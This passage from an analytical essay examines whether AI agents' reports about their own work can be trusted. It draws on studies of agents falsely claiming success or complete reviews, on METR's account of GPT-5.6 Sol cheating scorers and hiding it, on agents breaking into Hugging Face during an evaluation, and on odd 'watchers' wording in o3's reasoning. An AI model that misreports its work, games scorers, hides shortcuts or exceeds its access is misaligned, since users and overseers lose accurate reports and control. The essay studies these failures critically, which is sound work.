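Fenoglio is persuasive about responsibility. If the summariser leaves out a finding and a company acts on its summary, nobody will hold the summariser responsible, and an accurate report of its inner state wouldn't change that. His view of correctness is less convincing. If Wu and Xiao had run one of their games and never opened the log, some of the signs used in the game would still have led a partner to act on the wrong state. Anyone who read the log later would discover those failures rather than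 cause them.

He could reply that the designers made these events failures by choosing the reward. That is true, and it counts seriously against the idea that the agents created their standard by themselves. But people can set a standard without being present each time something meets or misses it, as the editor does with her list of findings.

### Odd words in written reasoning

Large language models may also be developing their own ways of using words. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The paper reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 used ordinary English words, such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "watchers", where their usual meanings made little sense.

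The researchers had to infer how the model used such words from the passages around them. "Watchers", for instance, seems to refer to whoever might be monitoring the model. A linguist would begin with an unknown language in this way, much as the explorer in Wittgenstein's remark 243 has to. The task is harder here than in the game with seven signs, because nobody has a list of the states that the words might track. A word that often appears just before a deceptive answer might mean something like deception. It might also be a habit that training happened to strengthen because it appeared in successful attempts, in which case it may not mean anything.

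Researchers could test whether "watchers" means "the people monitoring this test" by adapting a method from Wu and Xiao, who replaced one sign with another and measured the effect on the partner. Here, researchers would replace the word with that phrase throughout a piece of reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the model went on to do the same things, but did something different when the replacement was "the other players", that would be good evidence for the translation. If it did the same things whatever the replacement, the word probably had no effect on what the model did. This test would be better than asking the model for a definition, which could be as unreliable as its other self-reports.

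## Self-assessment in deployed systems

Researchers can compare what an agent says it has done with the traces its work leaves, such as changed files, a command log or a database entry. They can do this even though nobody plants a state in an agent before giving it ordinary work.

### Agents that report success

AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated apps, such as email, shopping and payments. When an agent finishes a task, it writes "success" or "fail" in a database, and a separate program then checks whether the apps are in the state the task required. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 1,879 runs that failed the program's check and in which the agent had recorded a verdict. In 1,425 of them (76%), the agent had written "success". The models were old, GPT-4o among them, and the figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often a "success" was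 true.

Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, like a summariser that gives everything a 1. Each verdict was still true or false, since the program's check didn't depend on it, but a reader could learn from it only that the agent had stopped.

The same study covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failures ended with the agent claiming success, for instance by reporting a refund it had never issued. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% of failures did. An agent may find it harder to end a conversation with a false claim when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work. Advani is rightly cautious about this explanation, because only one group of tasks let the customer check and it contained just 15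 false successes.

A separate judge doesn't help much if it relies on the agent's own claim of success. Advani asked five language models to identify the false successes among these conversations. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models each attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another instance of the same model then inspected the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% on average but succeeded on 35% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%. The models also overrated code that other models had written,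 so a preference for their own code doesn't explain the gap.

The models' estimates barely separated good code from bad, scoring between 0.51 and 0.58 on the scale where guessing gives 0.5. This is a more serious problem than a constant overestimate, which engineers could subtract. Estimates that the models made before any code was written did slightly better, although with so few tasks the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer.

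Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates by 11 percentage points for correct code and 12 for faulty code, so the instruction didn't make the model better at telling the two apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for faulty code than for correct code, but again the difference could be due to chance.

An agent may not know whether its code works, but it has less excuse for being wrong about which files it has read, because its own record shows this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve recent models sets of files to review, all small enough for the model to take in at once. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It falsely claimed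 a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so we can't assume the same rates in ordinary work.

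In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which people used agents on their own projects. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and 23% of these episodes involved inaccurate self-reporting. Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became less frequent overall, but the share that concerned self-reports grew. These figures don't include false reports that no developer noticed.

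Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided this gap by sampling reports whether or not anyone had complained. They compared 435 reports with records of the work and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. The developers had all agreed to publish their logs, and agents in private companies may behave differently.

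The percentages from these studies aren't comparable, because each is a share of something different.

| Study | Outside check | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani (AppWorld) | A program that inspects the apps | 1,879 failed runs with a verdict | 76% marked "success" |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Tests of the code | 100 tasks for each of three models | Average estimates of 61–77%, success rates of 22–35% |
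| Smyth and colleagues | The record of what the agent read | 774 incomplete reviews | 80% misleading |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections | 16,118 episodes | 23% involved inaccurate self-reports |
| Yang and colleagues | Annotators with the work records | 435 reports | 37% with an unfaithful claim |

Many of the false reports that Yang and colleagues describe accompanied real work. In one case, a user wanted an agent to update a particular pull request, a proposed change to a shared project. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the pull request hadn't changed. The tests were an outside check and their result was correct, but they didn't test the agent's claim that it had updated the pull request.

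### Passing the scorer and doing the task

In June, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into a related problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

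The answer depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as attempts that raise the score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task in three attempts, gets past the scorer by cheating in four, and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% (3/10) if cheating counts as failure, 70% (7/10) if it counts as success, and 50% (3/6) if the four cheating attempts are excluded. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these three ways of counting cheating gave very different time horizons.

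| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this changed none of its conclusions.)

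All three calculations used the same attempts by the model and differed only in the success criterion. If success meant only passing the scorer, the highest figure would be the right one and no attempt would count as cheating. METR can call an attempt cheating because the task has rules that the scorer doesn't fully enforce. Unlike the summariser's register, the scorer was outside the model, but its results were still unreliable. Once a model can find out what a scorer checks for and supply it without doing the task, the model partly controls its score, which Sutton and Barto's rule about rewards is supposed to prevent.

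In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Smyth and colleagues cite the incident as an extreme case of pursuing apparent rather than actual success. That is a natural reading, though an agent might also study a scorer to find out what its task requires.

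### Claude's rating of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level AL4 on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it can do large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5.

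Claude also supplied the ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

This self-assessment isn't circular. If a researcher had to correct Claude at every step of an experiment, a rating of AL4 is wrong, whatever the grader concludes. But if, for instance, Claude tends to overlook corrections people make in conversation, the grader may overlook them too, since it is also a Claude model.

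Small errors in distinguishing AL3 from AL4 could also change the 26% figure for AL4. If more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4 and 26% is at AL4, at least 64% is at AL3. If the grader rated a tenth of that AL3 work one level too low, the correct figure for AL4 would be about 32%. If a quarter of the work rated AL4 really needed close direction, it would be about 20%. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is harder to explain by such errors, provided that the grader applied the same standard to both months.

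People with access to the records could test the index by rating a sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', which would make such a test possible. Neither Ghaffary nor Mint mentions any outside check of the ratings themselves.

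### Proofs that a program can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, many of them include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

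When a model writes a manuscript claiming to prove a theorem, it is judging its own success. If the manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader can test that judgment without trusting the model, because the checking program rejects invalid steps. Otherwise, the reader has to rely on the model or wait for a mathematician to check the argument. The unchecked theorems are still true or false, but we don't yet know how accurate the model's judgments about them are.

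Even when a proof is written in Lean, somebody has to check that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript, much as somebody had to look at the pull request after the 225 tests had passed. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model wrote in Lean that this holds for every even number from 4 to 100, proved it, and called the result a proof of the conjecture. Lean would accept the proof, but the manuscript's claim to have proved the conjecture would be false.

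### What the agents were trying to do

A valid proof shows that a model succeeded, but neither a valid proof nor a false report shows what the model was aiming at. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent. Their rates are easier to trust because nobody had to infer an agent's intent to calculate them, but for the same reason, the rates alone can't show what the agents wanted.

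Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations and test neither. One is that the graders used in training may have been unable to tell a thorough review from a convincing description of one, so training rewarded the description. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, and responded by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

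Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the agents always did the work they reported, so the work and the report occurred together, as the doors and the color red did in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. An agent could then have learned to aim at the report, and nobody would have noticed until it was given a task long enough that the work took a lot of effort.

An agent might also write "I reviewed every file" without having any goal, just because reviews usually contain such sentences. Logs of real sessions aren't enough to tell whether it had one. In 48% of the episodes of inaccurate self-reporting that Tang and colleagues studied, the conversation didn't reveal the cause.

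Concealment is better evidence of a goal than a false claim alone. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to hide its misbehaviour. A system that hides a shortcut behaves as if it can tell the shortcut from the task, which a habit of writing cheerful reports wouldn't explain. It could still be hiding the shortcut to get a high score, to please the user, or to avoid interruption while it pursues something else.

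An interpretationist, who looks for the aims that make the best sense of everything a system does, would want to see the same agent in different circumstances. Researchers could give it the same files to review twice, telling it only one of those times that the user will see a list of the files it opened. If it falsely claimed a complete review only when the user couldn't check, that would suggest it was trying to look successful. If it made the false claim both times, habit or simple error would be more likely. Of these studies, Advani's comparison of telecom tasks with airline and retail tasks comes closest to this experiment, but those tasks differed in more than whether the customer could check.
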